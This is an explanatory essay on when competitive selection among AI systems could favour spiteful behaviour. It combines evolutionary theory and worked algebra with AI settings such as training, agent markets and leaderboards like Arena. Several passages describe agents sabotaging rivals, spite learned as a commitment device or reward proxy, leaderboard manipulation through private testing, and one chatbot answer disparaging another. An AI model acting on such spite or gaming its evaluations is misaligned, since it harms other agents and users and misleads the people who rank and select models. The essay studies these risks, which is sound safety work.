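# When AI systems can affect their competitors' payoffs, and when selection can therefore favour spite

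## What spite is and what it means to affect a rival's payoff

Spite is behaviour that harms both the one who does it and somebody else. How such behaviour could emerge has long puzzled people who study evolution, and Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021) raise the question in *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*. Many of the answers depend on competition. If success means finishing ahead of somebody, a loss can be worth taking when the other party loses more.

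AI systems compete when developers rank them on tests, when companies choose between them, and when AI agents (systems that act, for instance by buying, bidding or sending messages) meet in shared markets. Several researchers have therefore asked whether the processes that determine which systems last could also make them spiteful. The answer depends largely on whether one system can affect another's result.

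### Two runners and a coach

A coach has one place left on a team and two runners who want it. She times both over 400 metres and keeps the faster one. Each runner's time is her *payoff*, the measure of her success. An AI system's payoff might be money, a test score, a user rating or the reward it receives in training. The runners are *rivals* because the coach compares them to decide whom to keep. Two AI systems are rivals in the same sense when a person or an automatic procedure compares them to decide which to keep, copy, train further or use more.

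Suppose two runners race in separate lanes, and both badly want to win. Neither can affect the other's time, so each can win only by running faster. If they share a lane, either can trip the other. This creates a *payoff channel*, a path by which one agent's action changes another agent's payoff. If tripping slows the tripper by half a second and her rival by three seconds, she runs a worse time than she could have, but she may win because her rival lost more time.

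(Someone might object that a fast runner in a separate lane does affect the other, by pushing her into second place. That is true of the place and false of the time. The coach works out the places afterwards, from times that neither runner could alter for the other. This is why it helps to keep the payoff apart from the comparison of payoffs.)

A *counterparty* is an agent one trades or bargains with. A shop that sells a runner her shoes is her counterparty but not her rival, because no coach will choose between them. If she walks out over the price, the shop loses a sale and she goes without shoes, which if anything helps the other runner. But if the two runners haggle with each other over the last pair of spikes, each is both the other's counterparty and her rival. Counterparties and rivals are easy to confuse when AI agents bargain, because a buying agent wants a lower price and a selling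 agent wants a higher one, yet the two may never be compared with each other.

### Spiteful acts and selfish harm

The standard way to classify social behaviour comes from the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who sorted acts by whether they help or hurt the actor and whether they help or hurt the recipient. *Social semantics* (West, Griffin and Gardner, 2007), a guide to the field's vocabulary, sets out the four resulting categories. Here they are, with the runners as examples.

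| | The other runner gains | The other runner loses |
|---|---|---|
| **The actor gains** | Mutual benefit: the two take turns at the front to break the wind | Selfish harm: she cuts in to take the shorter inside line |
| **The actor loses** | Altruism: she stops to help the other up after a fall | Spite: she breaks stride to trip the other |

Most harm belongs in the top right box, where the actor gains and the other party loses. A firm that wins a customer from a competitor hurts the competitor, and the firm's profit is enough to explain why it does so. A *spiteful act* lowers the actor's own payoff as well as the other's.

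How one counts the costs makes a surprising difference. West and colleagues count them over a whole lifetime and in absolute terms, so that the test is whether the actor ends up with more or fewer surviving offspring than it would otherwise have had. Whether it has more than its neighbours is beside the point. This accounting moves a good deal of nasty behaviour out of the spite box. Some theorists had suggested, for example, that animals might hold territories larger than they need, at a cost to themselves, in order to shut others out. Patel, West and Biernaskie (2020) redid the sums in *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite*. Harm to a neighbour thins out the competition, they point out, and part of that relief comes back to the actor or its offspring. In a well-mixed population of *N* individuals, indiscriminate harm spreads when

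$$-c + \frac{b}{N} > 0,$$

where *c* is the direct cost of doing the harm, *b* is the total benefit of the reduced competition, and 1/*N* is the fraction of that benefit which returns to the actor. If the inequality holds, the actor has come out ahead, and the oversized territory is selfish. True spite, on their account, requires an actor that can aim its harm at individuals less closely related to it than the bystanders who benefit.

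Whether an AI system's harmful act counts as spite can depend on whether we measure the effect on the actor in descendants (copies, successors, users won over) or in payoff. If we count descendants, harm that selection rewards because it weakens competition has benefited the actor, so it is selfish almost by definition. If we count payoff, the runner who loses half a second by tripping her rival has acted spitefully, whatever the coach then decides. Payoff seems the more useful measure here, because training procedures and buyers go by scores and money, and because it leaves open whether a given loss ever helps the actor survive.

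Watson, Morgan and colleagues (2024) study human spite in *Investigating the effects of social information on spite in an online game*. They use "functional or psychological spite" for behaviour that leaves both parties worse off in the short term and may or may not help the actor later. In their game, a participant could give up one point to take three from an anonymous partner, up to a limit of ten points for thirty. An agent's *absolute payoff* is what it earns whatever others earn, and its *relative payoff* is its own payoff minus the average payoff of its rivals. A participant who went to the limit would therefore lose ten points in absolute payoff but gain twenty in relative payoff. Only absolute payoff affected the cash bonus, which depended on a player's own points. Participants could also give up ten points to give their partner thirty. The 346 participants tended to be generous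 overall, though less so after reading that earlier players had been spiteful.

### Spiteful motives

Biologists' analysis of spite assumes nothing about what an organism wants, and they apply it to wasps and bacteria alike. They often describe spite as harming oneself "in order to" harm another more, which can mislead because it suggests a motive. A *spiteful motive* does concern what an agent wants. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it is intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. Their definition covers a general taste for harming others, hatred of one particular group, and vengefulness, but not punishing a cheat merely to stop the cheating.

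Harmful acts and malicious motives can each occur without the other. A runner who trips her rival may simply want the place, and a malicious runner kept to her own lane will still run a clean race. Watson and colleagues describe two animal experiments designed to infer motive from behaviour. Chimpanzees were most likely to remove a partner's access to food when the partner had stolen it, which looks like punishment. Capuchin monkeys were equally likely to do so whenever the partner had more food, however the partner had obtained it, which looks like spite.

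The same problem matters in practice for AI systems, because developers see behaviour in training and have to guess how it will carry over to deployment. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* warns that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. For example, an agent that sabotaged an opponent only to win a game might stop when the game ends, but one that had come to value the opponent's loss might continue.

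Macé and colleagues see four ways in which training could produce the motive:

- Spite can work as a commitment device. If others believe that an agent will bear heavy costs to hurt them, they may give in to its demands.
- Spite can be a direct proxy for reward. If a training scheme picks out the highest-scoring agent in a group, then lowering the others' scores raises the chance of being picked.
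- A model may learn spite by imitating people who retaliate when it does them no good.
- It may also arise by accident, when something harmless learned in training generalises badly.

Only the direct proxy requires the harmed party to be a rival. A commitment device works on counterparties, and it can raise an agent's absolute payoff even if nobody compares the two sides. Imitation requires no contest. A spiteful act by an AI system is therefore weak evidence by itself that competition produced it.

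### Where selection acts on AI systems

Selection is any process that keeps or multiplies some agents, models or behaviours over others according to their results, whether or not anyone intends the outcome. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), an experiment with large language models (LLMs, the technology behind current chatbots), notes that evolution drives behaviour in both biology and economics even when individuals are unaware of it. It also observes that warnings about AI evolution have so far been largely abstract. This is fair, and it helps to be specific about where selection happens.

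In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task, a scoring rule assigns a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) call this kind of step-by-step adjustment the most salient selection pressure on today's most powerful systems. They compare it to the growth of a single organism. They see a closer parallel to natural selection in the choices that developers, consumers and regulators make about which models to use, ban or copy.

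Developers make such a choice when they train several versions of a model and release one. That version may then become the starting point for the next model. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats this as inheritance. Fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) passes traits from parent to child, and models with high benchmark scores attract more use and so leave more descendants. This is an assumption of the simulation, which uses abstract distributions of beliefs and doesn't measure how strong the effect is among real models. The assumption seems about right as a description of how the industry works.

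Selection also happens through users' choices. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) models 512 people who each run an AI assistant and tell one another which model they use, what general attitude they have asked it to take, and how satisfied they are. Less successful users imitate more successful ones, copying the pairing of model and attitude because they generally cannot see the strategy that the assistant carries out. With selection at moderate strength and some random variation, no pairing takes over completely, and the population keeps fluctuating around a favoured mix.

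Prompts and agent designs can spread faster still, because copying text or software needs no retraining. Hammond and colleagues report a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a repeated game of cooperation and later generations could inherit the strategies that had done well. Populations built on Claude maintained cooperation rates of around 80 to 90 per cent. Those built on GPT-4 began near 70 per cent and declined, while those built on Gemini were the most erratic and often fell below 60 per cent. Those models are long out of date, but the result still shows that the same selection rule can produce quite different levels of cooperation depending on the underlying model.

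### Who counts as a rival depends on what survives

These processes select different things. Training selects behaviour, or whatever inside the model produces it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, says we should expect AIs to have cognitive patterns, including motivations, that lead to behaviour which gets those patterns selected. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose a larger unit, the character. They argue that a language model first learns to simulate many characters, and later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, rewarding one harmful trick might also bring out a nastier character. Market competition selects a model or a developer's whole product line.

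Suppose two shops run their sales through copies of the same model, and one copy spends money to ruin a sale for the other. If the model is what persists, the copies are not rivals, because both are the same model and the sabotage lowers its total earnings. If shopkeepers copy prompts from whichever shop earns more, the two shops' prompts are rivals, and the sabotage might help one of them spread. If a developer's product line is what persists, its rival is another developer's line, and sabotage between the two shops only hurts the developer that sells to both.

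In some training methods, the rivals are a model's own attempts at the same task, each scored against the others. When the attempts run separately, none can interfere with how another performs.

### What competition might breed

Hammond and colleagues discuss spite under the heading of undesirable dispositions from competition. They think human evolution plausibly favoured conflict-prone traits such as vengefulness, aggression, deception and spitefulness towards out-groups. Machine-learning systems trained in more competitive multi-agent settings could acquire similar traits. They say this might happen if developers select systems on their performance relative to other agents, so that "one agent's loss becomes another's gain", or if the agents' objectives are fundamentally opposed, as when several must control one limited resource.

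Selection pressure differs from competitive pressure, and agents may compete fiercely in a setting where nothing adapts. For example, two bidding programs that nobody updates or replaces can compete hard in every auction without either becoming more spiteful.

All this is conjecture, as they acknowledge. Later in the same chapter, they say it is still largely unknown whether agents rewarded for relative performance are more prone to conflict than agents rewarded for absolute performance. Human training data is a competing explanation. People often treat a negotiation as a fight over a fixed pie when both sides could gain, and a model trained on human text may pick up the habit even if its training involves no contests.

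The argument from relative performance also has a gap. On a relative measure, one agent's loss is another's gain, but an agent can exploit this only if it can cause the loss. Macé and colleagues' advice reflects this condition, since they recommend selecting on absolute performance in environments "where candidate models interact with one another". Where candidates never interact, a harmful disposition has no effect on rivals, so selection cannot favour it for the harm it does. Exams and boxing matches both produce rankings, but a boxer can directly worsen an opponent's result and an exam candidate usually can't. AI systems now work in settings like each of these, and in many that fall in between, so we need to identify where one system's actions can affect another's result.

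## Why selection can favour spite only where harm reaches rivals

A little algebra shows why a boxer can gain by hurting a rival and an exam candidate can't. Suppose *N* agents compete, and $p_i$ is the payoff of agent *i*. Its relative payoff is

$$R_i = p_i - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} p_j .$$

The first term is the agent's payoff, and the second is its rivals' average payoff. If selection keeps the agents with the highest $R_i$, a rival's loss helps an agent.

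If nothing agent *i* does can change any rival's payoff, the second term is a fixed number. The action that gives the agent its highest $R_i$ must then also give it its highest $p_i$. An agent that spends *c* on trying to harm a rival lowers the first term by *c* and leaves the second where it was, so its relative payoff falls by exactly *c*. In the race with separate lanes, a runner who slows down to shout at the other one has lost half a second for nothing. (If the shouting puts the other runner off, there is a payoff channel after all.)

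The same holds for many other rules, such as keeping the fastest runner, keeping the top three, or holding a lottery in which faster runners get more tickets. The argument depends only on the fact that, under all of these rules, running slower never improves a runner's chances if the other runners' times stay the same. A failed attempt to harm rivals leaves their times unchanged and slows the runner who tried it, so it can't help. Sometimes it doesn't hurt either, since a runner who is winning by five seconds still wins after wasting one.

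A few selection rules can reward underperformance. If a coach sends the fastest runner to another club and keeps the second fastest, a runner may benefit from slowing down, but doing so doesn't worsen anyone else's time.

### Gambling is not spite

Even when an agent can't affect its rivals' payoffs, a ranking can reward behaviour that lowers the agent's own average payoff. Suppose one runner always finishes in 59 seconds. Her rival can finish in 60 every time, or she can start faster and finish in 58 half the time and 64 the other half. The fast start worsens her average to 61 seconds, but she wins half the races instead of none.

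This isn't spite, because the other runner finishes in 59 seconds either way. It doesn't contradict the algebra, which rules out only acts that leave an agent worse off whatever its luck. A developer who ranks models and finds that the winners have poor average scores might suspect sabotage, but gambling alone could explain the result.

### How much harm is enough

Now suppose that agent *i* can pay *c* to reduce one rival's payoff by *h*. Its own payoff falls by *c*, and the average of its rivals' payoffs falls by *h*/(*N* − 1). The change in its relative payoff is

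$$\Delta R_i = -c + \frac{h}{N-1},$$

which is positive when $h > c(N-1)$. If the same act reduces every rival's payoff by *h*, the rivals' average falls by the full *h*, and the act pays whenever $h > c$. Here are the thresholds when the harm costs the actor 1.

| Number of agents compared | Harm needed if it hits one rival | Harm needed per rival if it hits all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | more than 1 | more than 1 |
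| 10 | more than 9 | more than 1 |
| 100 | more than 99 | more than 1 |

If an agent gives up one point to take three from a single rival, its relative payoff rises in a group of two or three, stays the same in a group of four, and falls in any larger group.

Harming a rival helps bystanders more than it helps the agent that does the harm. Suppose ten agents compete, and one loses 1 point to make another lose 12. The actor's relative payoff, measured against the average of the other nine, rises by a third of a point (12/9 − 1). Each of the eight bystanders gains about 1.4 points (13/9), because two of its rivals have lost points and it has lost none. In a large field, an agent would usually prefer that another agent did the harm.

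These thresholds apply when selection compares competitors with an average. Other rules can favour harm at much lower thresholds. When only first place counts, the second-placed competitor can gain by harming the leader, even in a large field. Suppose a hundred runners compete for one prize. The leader is on course to finish in 50 seconds, the second runner in 51, and everyone else in 60. If the second runner can trip the leader, losing half a second herself while the leader loses three, she wins. The leader loses only six times as much time as she does, far below the 99 times in the table.

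### Hamilton and Schaffer on small populations

Biologists derived the same threshold from genetics. Under Hamilton's rule, a gene for a social behaviour spreads when −*C* + *RB* > 0. *C* is the fitness the actor loses, *B* is the effect on the recipient's fitness, and *R* (a different quantity from the relative payoff above) is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much more likely than average the recipient is to carry the actor's genes. Harm makes *B* negative, so a harmful behaviour that also lowers the actor's fitness can spread only if *R* is negative too.

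How can relatedness be negative? Patel and colleagues trace one answer to a paper Hamilton published in 1970, in which he measured genetic similarity against the whole population, including the actor. The actor's relatedness to itself is 1, and relatedness averaged over everyone must be zero. In a well-mixed population, the other *N* − 1 individuals therefore have a relatedness of −1/(*N* − 1) each. This just says that if the average includes you, everybody else is slightly less like you than average. Putting that number into Hamilton's rule, with *B* = −*h*, gives

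$$-c + \frac{h}{N-1} > 0,$$

which is the condition we already had.

An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that no rare mutant can outperform once everybody has adopted it. In *Evolutionarily stable strategies for a finite population and a variable contest size*, Schaffer (1988) found more generally that an agent with such a strategy in a finite population acts both to raise its own payoff and to lower its competitors' payoffs. It does more to lower its competitors' payoffs as the population shrinks.

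*Evolutionary stability and Nash equilibrium in finite populations* (Ania, 2005) explains where the spite comes from. The residents have a mutant among their opponents, but the mutant doesn't face itself, so any harm it does to its opponents falls on the residents and not on itself. A strategy is stable only if no deviation leaves the deviator ahead of the rest, which amounts to maximising one's own payoff minus everyone else's.

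In an infinite population, the effect of a finite number of mutants on the residents is "infinitely diluted" (Molina and Earn, 2021). This matches the threshold *c*(*N* − 1), which grows without limit as *N* does.

### How strong the channel has to be

Selection doesn't always favour spite when a system can affect its rivals' payoffs. Economists have studied when it does by comparing evolutionary stability with Nash equilibrium, where each player does as well as it can for itself given what the others are doing. If the two coincide, selection on relative payoff produces the same outcome as self-interest.

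Ania proves that they coincide in two kinds of symmetric game. In a constant-sum game, the players' payoffs always add up to the same total, so an act that lowers the actor's own payoff must raise the others' combined payoff. In a game with weak payoff externalities, a player who changes strategy always affects its own payoff more than anyone else's, so a player who gives up payoff to harm a rival loses more than the rival does.

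Selection can favour spite in one of Ania's examples, shown here with illustrative numbers. Each member of a team chooses how much effort to make and receives three times the lowest effort on the team, minus their own effort. If everyone chooses 10, they each get 20. If one member drops to 9, that member gets 18 and the others get 17. The member who dropped loses two points but the others lose three each, so that member comes out ahead in a team of any size. The others can then improve their own payoffs by also dropping to 9, after which somebody can drop to 8. Any common level of effort is a Nash equilibrium in this game, but Ania shows that only zero effort, which gives everybody nothing, is evolutionarily stable.

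When agents can adjust their behaviour by small amounts, even a weak channel for harming rivals may be enough for selection to favour spite. Suppose two firms each choose how much to produce, production is free, and the price is 12 minus their total output. In the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes 4 units and earns 16. If one firm makes 4.1 instead, it earns 15.99 and its competitor earns 15.6, so the competitor loses forty times as much as the firm gives up. Each firm's profit curve is flat at its peak, so a small increase in its output barely reduces its own profit. The competitor's profit isn't at a peak with respect to that firm's output, so the same increase reduces it much more.

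Guse, Hehenkamp and Possajennikov (2008), in *On the Equivalence of Nash and Evolutionary Equilibrium in Finite Populations*, show that this holds for games with smoothly varying payoffs and an isolated Nash equilibrium away from the edge of the available choices. In such a game, Nash and evolutionary equilibrium can coincide only if a small change by one player has no effect on another's payoff at the Nash equilibrium. In the example with two firms, selection pushes output up until each firm makes 6 units and the price is zero. If one firm cuts back to 5 units, it earns 5 but its competitor earns 6.

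Whether selection can favour spite therefore depends on the type of action as well as the channel through which harm reaches rivals. A bidding agent can act spitefully by raising its bid by a cent, which may reduce its own payoff very little. An agent that must either delete a competitor's file or leave it alone can't start with such a small sacrifice.

### Small comparisons inside large populations

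In the threshold *c*(*N* − 1), *N* is the number of agents being compared, which may be much smaller than the population. Spite might therefore be a problem even in a market with millions of AI agents.

*Pairwise Competition and the Replicator Equation* (Morgan and Steiglitz, 2003) shows this with the Hawk–Dove game, a standard model of animals contesting a resource. Two Doves share the resource, a Hawk takes all of it from a Dove, and two Hawks fight and get hurt. If the resource is worth 1 and the harm from fighting is 2, the average payoffs are as follows:

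| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Payoff to a Hawk** | −½ | 1 |
| **Payoff to a Dove** | 0 | ½ |

The usual model of selection compares each type's average payoff with the average for the whole population. Hawks do well when they are rare, because they mostly meet Doves. Once they make up half the population, the two types do equally well and the Hawks stop spreading. Spite cannot evolve in this model, because Hawks decline when they exceed that share. At 80 per cent, for instance, a Hawk averages −0.2 and a Dove 0.1.

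Morgan and Steiglitz change only the comparison. After each contest, the individual with the lower payoff may switch to its opponent's type, with a probability proportional to the difference in their payoffs. When two Hawks meet, nothing changes. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets 1 and the Dove gets 0, so the Dove may become a Hawk but the Hawk never becomes a Dove. Hawks therefore take over the whole population, and everyone gets −½ when everyone could have had ½. Once more than half the population are Hawks, a Hawk earns less on average than it would as a Dove, but Hawks still spread because they harm the Doves they meet more than they harm themselves.

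Selection can favour spite in an infinite population, even though a single mutant can harm only a vanishing fraction of the others, because the mutant's success depends on the one opponent it faces.

Most real selection probably lies between the two models. Let *G* be the table of payoffs, and let $G^T$ be the same table with rows and columns swapped, which gives the opponent's payoffs. Morgan and Steiglitz show that intermediate cases behave like the usual model with *G* replaced by

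$$G - \beta G^T .$$

The parameter β sets how much an opponent's loss counts relative to one's own gain, from not at all at β = 0 to equally at β = 1. (Morgan and Steiglitz call it α; the β comes from Karev's *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (2024).) Morgan and Steiglitz simulated a population of 1,000 with a resource worth 0.4 and a fighting cost of 0.6. The number of Hawks settled at 667 when β was 0 and at 815 when β was 0.1. When β was 0.2 or 0.4, all 1,000 became Hawks. They think β is likely to be small in nature, where an animal's success depends on more than its last fight.

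What would set β for a real process? Karev reports a 2011 result by Hilbe that helps here. If individuals from an infinite population interact and reproduce in random groups of size *N*, selection behaves like the usual model with the payoff table $G - (G + G^T)/N$. Rearranged, this is proportional to

$$G - \frac{1}{N-1}G^T,$$

so β is 1/(*N* − 1), the size of Hamilton's negative relatedness. In the simulated game, the value of 0.2 at which Doves die out corresponds to groups of six. A developer who tests a thousand candidates in interacting pairs and keeps the better of each pair has, for this purpose, a population of two.

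### The dispute over indiscriminate spite

Biologists have argued since the 1970s about whether evolution can favour spite aimed at nobody in particular. Verner proposed it to explain oversized territories. Rothstein replied that such traits would spread very slowly except in the smallest populations, and could never be stable even if they spread. Knowlton and Parker then modelled the question in *An evolutionarily stable strategy approach to indiscriminate spite* (1979) and found that spite could be stable, but that a large population would have little of it.

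Patel and colleagues rebuilt the territory model and got the same answer for how much land an animal should try to take. That amount halves whenever the population doubles. They disagree with the original only about whether to call the behaviour spiteful or selfish. In their condition from the previous section, −*c* + *b*/*N* > 0, the total benefit *b* of reduced competition is *c* + *h*, because the actor loses *c* and the victim loses *h*. The condition then simplifies to *h* > *c*(*N* − 1), so the prediction is the same under either label.

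The requirement that a spiteful actor spare its relatives matters more in practice. *An evolutionary analysis of the relationship between spite and altruism* (Lehmann, Bargum and Reuter, 2006) explains why relatives matter. In a population of constant size, gains and losses in surviving offspring must add up to zero, so an act that is spiteful towards some individuals is automatically altruistic towards others.

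In one model, young animals attack immigrants at a cost to their own survival. If the cost to the attackers' parent is 15 per cent of the damage done and each local group has five breeding adults, the formulas imply that attacking benefits the parent when fewer than about 19 per cent of the young migrate. Between 19 and about 35 per cent, the parent loses, but its nearby relatives gain enough for the behaviour to spread anyway. Above that, the behaviour dies out.

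Copies of an AI model are relatives in much this sense. Suppose *k* of the *N* agents in a market are copies of one model, and what survives depends on that model's average payoff compared with the average of the other agents. If one copy pays *c* to cost an outsider *h*, its model's average falls by *c*/*k* and the outsiders' average falls by *h*/(*N* − *k*). The harm pays when

$$h > c\,\frac{N-k}{k}.$$

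In a group of ten agents, selection favours a lone agent that harms another only if the harm is more than nine times its own loss. If five of the ten are copies, harm only slightly greater than the loss is enough, provided the copies can recognise each other and harm only the other agents. If a copy instead picks its victim at random from the other nine, it has a four-in-nine chance of hitting a fellow copy, and the harm must again be more than nine times the loss. Whether selection can favour harm therefore depends heavily on whether AI agents can recognise copies of themselves.

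### Four conditions

Comparison can make costly harm worthwhile only if four things are true.

1. The harm reaches another agent's payoff.
2. That agent is a rival, meaning that the comparison includes it.
3. The gain in relative standing exceeds the cost.
4. The result affects which behaviour persists.

The first two depend on the setting rather than on the agents, and one can often check them before running anything. They give four cases.

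| | The other agent is in the comparison | The other agent is not in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm can reach it** | Two runners share a lane. Harm can pay if it is cheap enough. | A tournament has two pools, and agents play the other pool but are ranked within their own. Harm lowers a payoff that nobody compares with the actor's. |
| **Harm cannot reach it** | Models take the same benchmark separately. Attempts at harm only waste effort. | Two agents work for unconnected firms. Neither has a way to harm the other or a reason in the comparison to try. |

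The third condition is a matter of degree, and the thresholds above show how much it depends on the size of the comparison group, the number of rivals an act can harm, and the rule for picking winners. The fourth condition, which is easy to forget, fails for any agents that nobody updates or replaces.

The conditions concern actual payoffs, which agents can misjudge. *Resolving selfish and spiteful interdependent conflict* (2024) describes people who accept a loss to harm somebody because they believe the harm will ultimately benefit them, and reports that such beliefs commonly lead to human conflict. An AI agent could likewise mistake a counterparty for a rival. Selection would then work against the harm, but only if somebody measured how much it reduced the agent's own payoff.

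### Routes to spite that need no rivals

Macé and colleagues think training could produce a spiteful motive in four ways, listed in the previous section. These ways differ in whether they need a payoff channel and whether they need a comparison.

| How the spite arises | Must harm be able to reach another agent? | Must the two be compared? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct proxy for reward | Yes | Usually |
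| Commitment device | Yes | No |
| Imitation of people | No | No |
| Faulty generalisation | No | No |

Spite as a direct proxy for reward fits the derivation most closely. It can arise when training ranks agents that can lower one another's scores. Zero-sum games differ slightly, because one player's loss is the other's gain and no act lowers both payoffs. But an agent that wants to win and an agent that wants its opponent to suffer will play the same moves, so training on these games rewards both motives equally. Training could therefore instil the spiteful motive even though the agent never performs a spiteful act.

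Spite works differently as a commitment device, and this limits the claim in this section's heading. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver plainly hates the other enough to prefer a crash, the other will swerve, and the hateful driver wins without being harmed. This works even if nobody compares the two drivers, but the threat needs a payoff channel, because nobody yields to a threat that can't hurt them. The threat must also be visible. Macé and colleagues cite theoretical work by Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, who found that selection doesn't favour a concern with other people's payoffs if others can't observe it.

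Selection can favour a spiteful motive towards a counterparty who isn't a rival, because of how the counterparty responds. But harming a non-rival doesn't improve the actor's standing relative to its rivals, so selection can't favour it for that reason. If the actor can't harm anyone, selection can't favour spite for either reason.

A model can learn spite by imitation without any other agent in training, and people provide many examples. Watson and colleagues note that spiteful acts are rare in other animals and surprisingly common in humans. Human revenge is also poorly suited to deterrence. According to a review quoted by Macé and colleagues, people choose punishments more to match the offence than to prevent the next one, and players in economic games take revenge on partners they know they will never meet again.

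Faulty generalisation can turn a useful habit into a spiteful one. Suppose several agents learn to cooperate because each would punish a single betrayal forever. If no agent betrays another in training, the punishment is never carried out, so its harshness never lowers any agent's payoff. Macé and colleagues point out that nothing in training would then make the punishment milder. They add that a model may learn a plain desire to punish more easily than it learns to calculate when punishment is worthwhile. In this example the habit began with a threat between agents, but faulty generalisation could also begin in a task with no other agents.

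Scoring agents on absolute payoff removes the reward for lowering rivals' payoffs, but it doesn't remove commitment devices or change what a model learned from people. To address these, Macé and colleagues suggest filtering the examples that models imitate and removing training games that resemble Chicken. They also suggest searching for inputs that provoke conflict and penalising spiteful responses. This last step may be necessary even where agents can't affect one another, because selection can't remove a spiteful disposition that never leads to a costly act in training.

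## Models tested separately and ranked on leaderboards

Researchers usually compare AI models by testing them more or less separately. They give every model the same fixed set of questions, mark the answers against a key and publish the scores in order. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes such fixed tests, or benchmarks, as the most common way to evaluate language models, partly because they are cheap and repeatable.

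### Fixed benchmarks

Suppose ten models take a test of 1,000 questions, and a company will buy only the one with the highest score. Although the purchase depends on how the models rank, each model's score is the number of questions it answers correctly, and its answers don't affect any other model's score. A model that used ten of its answers to denounce a competitor would lose up to ten marks without lowering the competitor's score. Models also can't affect each other's scores in longer tests that each takes alone, such as the single-player version of Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending business.

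The winner does take a sale from the runner-up, but only by scoring higher, which is ordinary selfish harm.

Chiang and colleagues warn that fixed tests can become contaminated, meaning that the test questions end up in the data developers use to train their models. This kind of cheating inflates the contaminated model's score, but it still doesn't change any other model's score.

When a leaderboard combines several tests, a new entrant can sometimes change the order of the models already on it. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) cites Zhang and Hardt's finding that this can happen if the leaderboard combines ranks instead of scores. Suppose model X beats model Y on two tests and loses to it on a third. X's ranks add up to 4 (1 + 1 + 2) and Y's add up to 5 (2 + 2 + 1), so X leads. Then two more models enter. Both finish behind X and Y on the first two tests, and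 between Y and X on the third. X's ranks now add up to 6 (1 + 1 + 4) and Y's still add up to 5, so Y leads, although neither model's answers have changed.

A developer who wanted Y to win could enter those two models. X and Y can't do anything similar by changing their answers, because a model that does worse on a test can only move the others up.

### Ranking models by votes

Many uses of a chatbot have no answer key, so Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, ranks models by its visitors' votes. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor writes a prompt, and the website chooses two models and shows their answers side by side without naming the models. The visitor votes that one answer is better, that they tie or that both are bad, and only then learns which models wrote them.

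Arena turns these votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry rule, which statisticians also use to rank players in sports. Each model *i* has a score $s_i$, and the chance that visitors prefer its answer to model *j*'s is

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}} .$$

If the two scores are equal, the chance is one half. If $s_i$ is 1.5 and $s_j$ is 0.5, the difference is 1 and the chance is about 73 per cent. Arena chooses the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. If there were only these two models and *i* had won 73 of their 100 battles, the fitted difference would be about 1. Arena publishes the scores on a stretched scale, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64 per cent of the time.

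Now suppose that *i* improves and wins 80 battles out of 100. The difference grows to about 1.4, so *j* does worse relative to *i* even though *j*'s answers are as good as before. This is a payoff channel that a fixed benchmark lacks, but *i* can use it only by writing answers that people prefer. Each vote that one model loses goes to the other, as in the constant-sum games where Ania found no room for spite.

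Even with three or more models, a model can't overtake any other under the Bradley–Terry rule by losing on purpose. The rule fits the scores so that each model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Suppose model A lost a battle to C on purpose, and B's score then fell further than any other model's. B's predicted chance of beating each opponent would fall, and so would its predicted number of wins. But B's actual number of wins hasn't changed, so this can't happen. No score can therefore fall further than A's own.

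*Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) proves that, for a family of such rules, doing worse in a comparison never raises one's own score.

### Could one answer attack the other?

In a side-by-side display, one answer could affect how a visitor rates the other, which a fixed test rules out. For example, an answer could warn the visitor that other chatbots often get this question wrong, and a trusting visitor might mark the other answer down. This is an inference from the page layout, not an experimental finding.

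Several things would blunt the attack. Each model receives the visitor's prompt but not the other model's answer, so it could only guess at the faults to mention. It couldn't safely name its target either, because Arena filters out conversations that contain the names of models or their makers, as Chiang and colleagues explain. Visitors might also dislike being warned. And if the warning did work, it would win the vote, which makes it selfish and not spiteful. (A judge that is itself a model might react differently, a possibility that belongs with peer grading.)

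### Private testing and unequal data

Developers can raise a model's rank in ways that the model itself can't. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Arena from January 2024 to April 2025, using records of about 2 million battles covering 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had entered its own models and noticed that Arena seemed to show them to visitors less often than other models.

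"The Leaderboard Illusion" reports that some developers tested many unreleased versions of a model at once and published a score only for the version they preferred. It lists 27 private versions that Meta tested between January and March 2025, before releasing Llama 4, and 10 that Google tested in the same period.

Every rating contains some luck, so the best of several ratings tends to be too high. To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. On Arena's scale, a model with a 17-point lead wins only about 52 per cent of the time. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

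Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the margins of error for the two identical copies overlapped. It estimated that private testing gives an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this advantage shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. It also said that any developer could test as many versions as the website had room for.

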